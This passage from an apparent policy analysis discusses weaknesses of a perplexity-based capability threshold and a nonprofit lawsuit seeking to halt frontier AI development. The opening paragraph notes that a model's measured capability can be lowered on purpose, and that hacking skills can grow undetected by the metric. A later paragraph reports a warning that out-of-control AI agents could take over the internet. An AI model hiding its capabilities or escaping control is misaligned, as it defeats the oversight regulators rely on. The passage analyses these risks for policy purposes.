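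The last objection is the most worrying for a regulator. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep adding dangerous skills without changing the model's score. A developer could also easily make a model look less capable by making its predictions slightly worse. Kaplan works for a competitor, but his criticism follows from how the measure works, and OpenAI can test it against the figures he published.

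### A lawsuit based on the companies' own warnings

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco rather than wait for legislators to choose a line. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

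There are many such warnings. 陈 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that without a slowdown, out-of-control AI agents could take over the internet within six months. A company cannot easily dismiss its own chief executive as uninformed, and a judge may reasonably ask why it is still building what its leaders describe this way.

Still, a warning about AI in general does not show what any one model will do. A judge asked to stop five companies would want to know which models are dangerous, how likely the harm is, and whether stopping these companies would prevent it or leave others to do the same work. Also, California's Unfair Competition Law normally lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits may therefore have to show a loss of their own before the court considers a danger to everybody else. The attorney general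 does not face this requirement in his suit against OpenAI.

Company lawyers already discourage staff from writing about danger, and if the case succeeded, companies would have a strong reason to stop talking about it in public too. Legislators would then lose some of the evidence they have relied on. Separately, Anthropic's draft would have blocked this kind of case by barring state courts from suspending a model on the ground of catastrophic risk.
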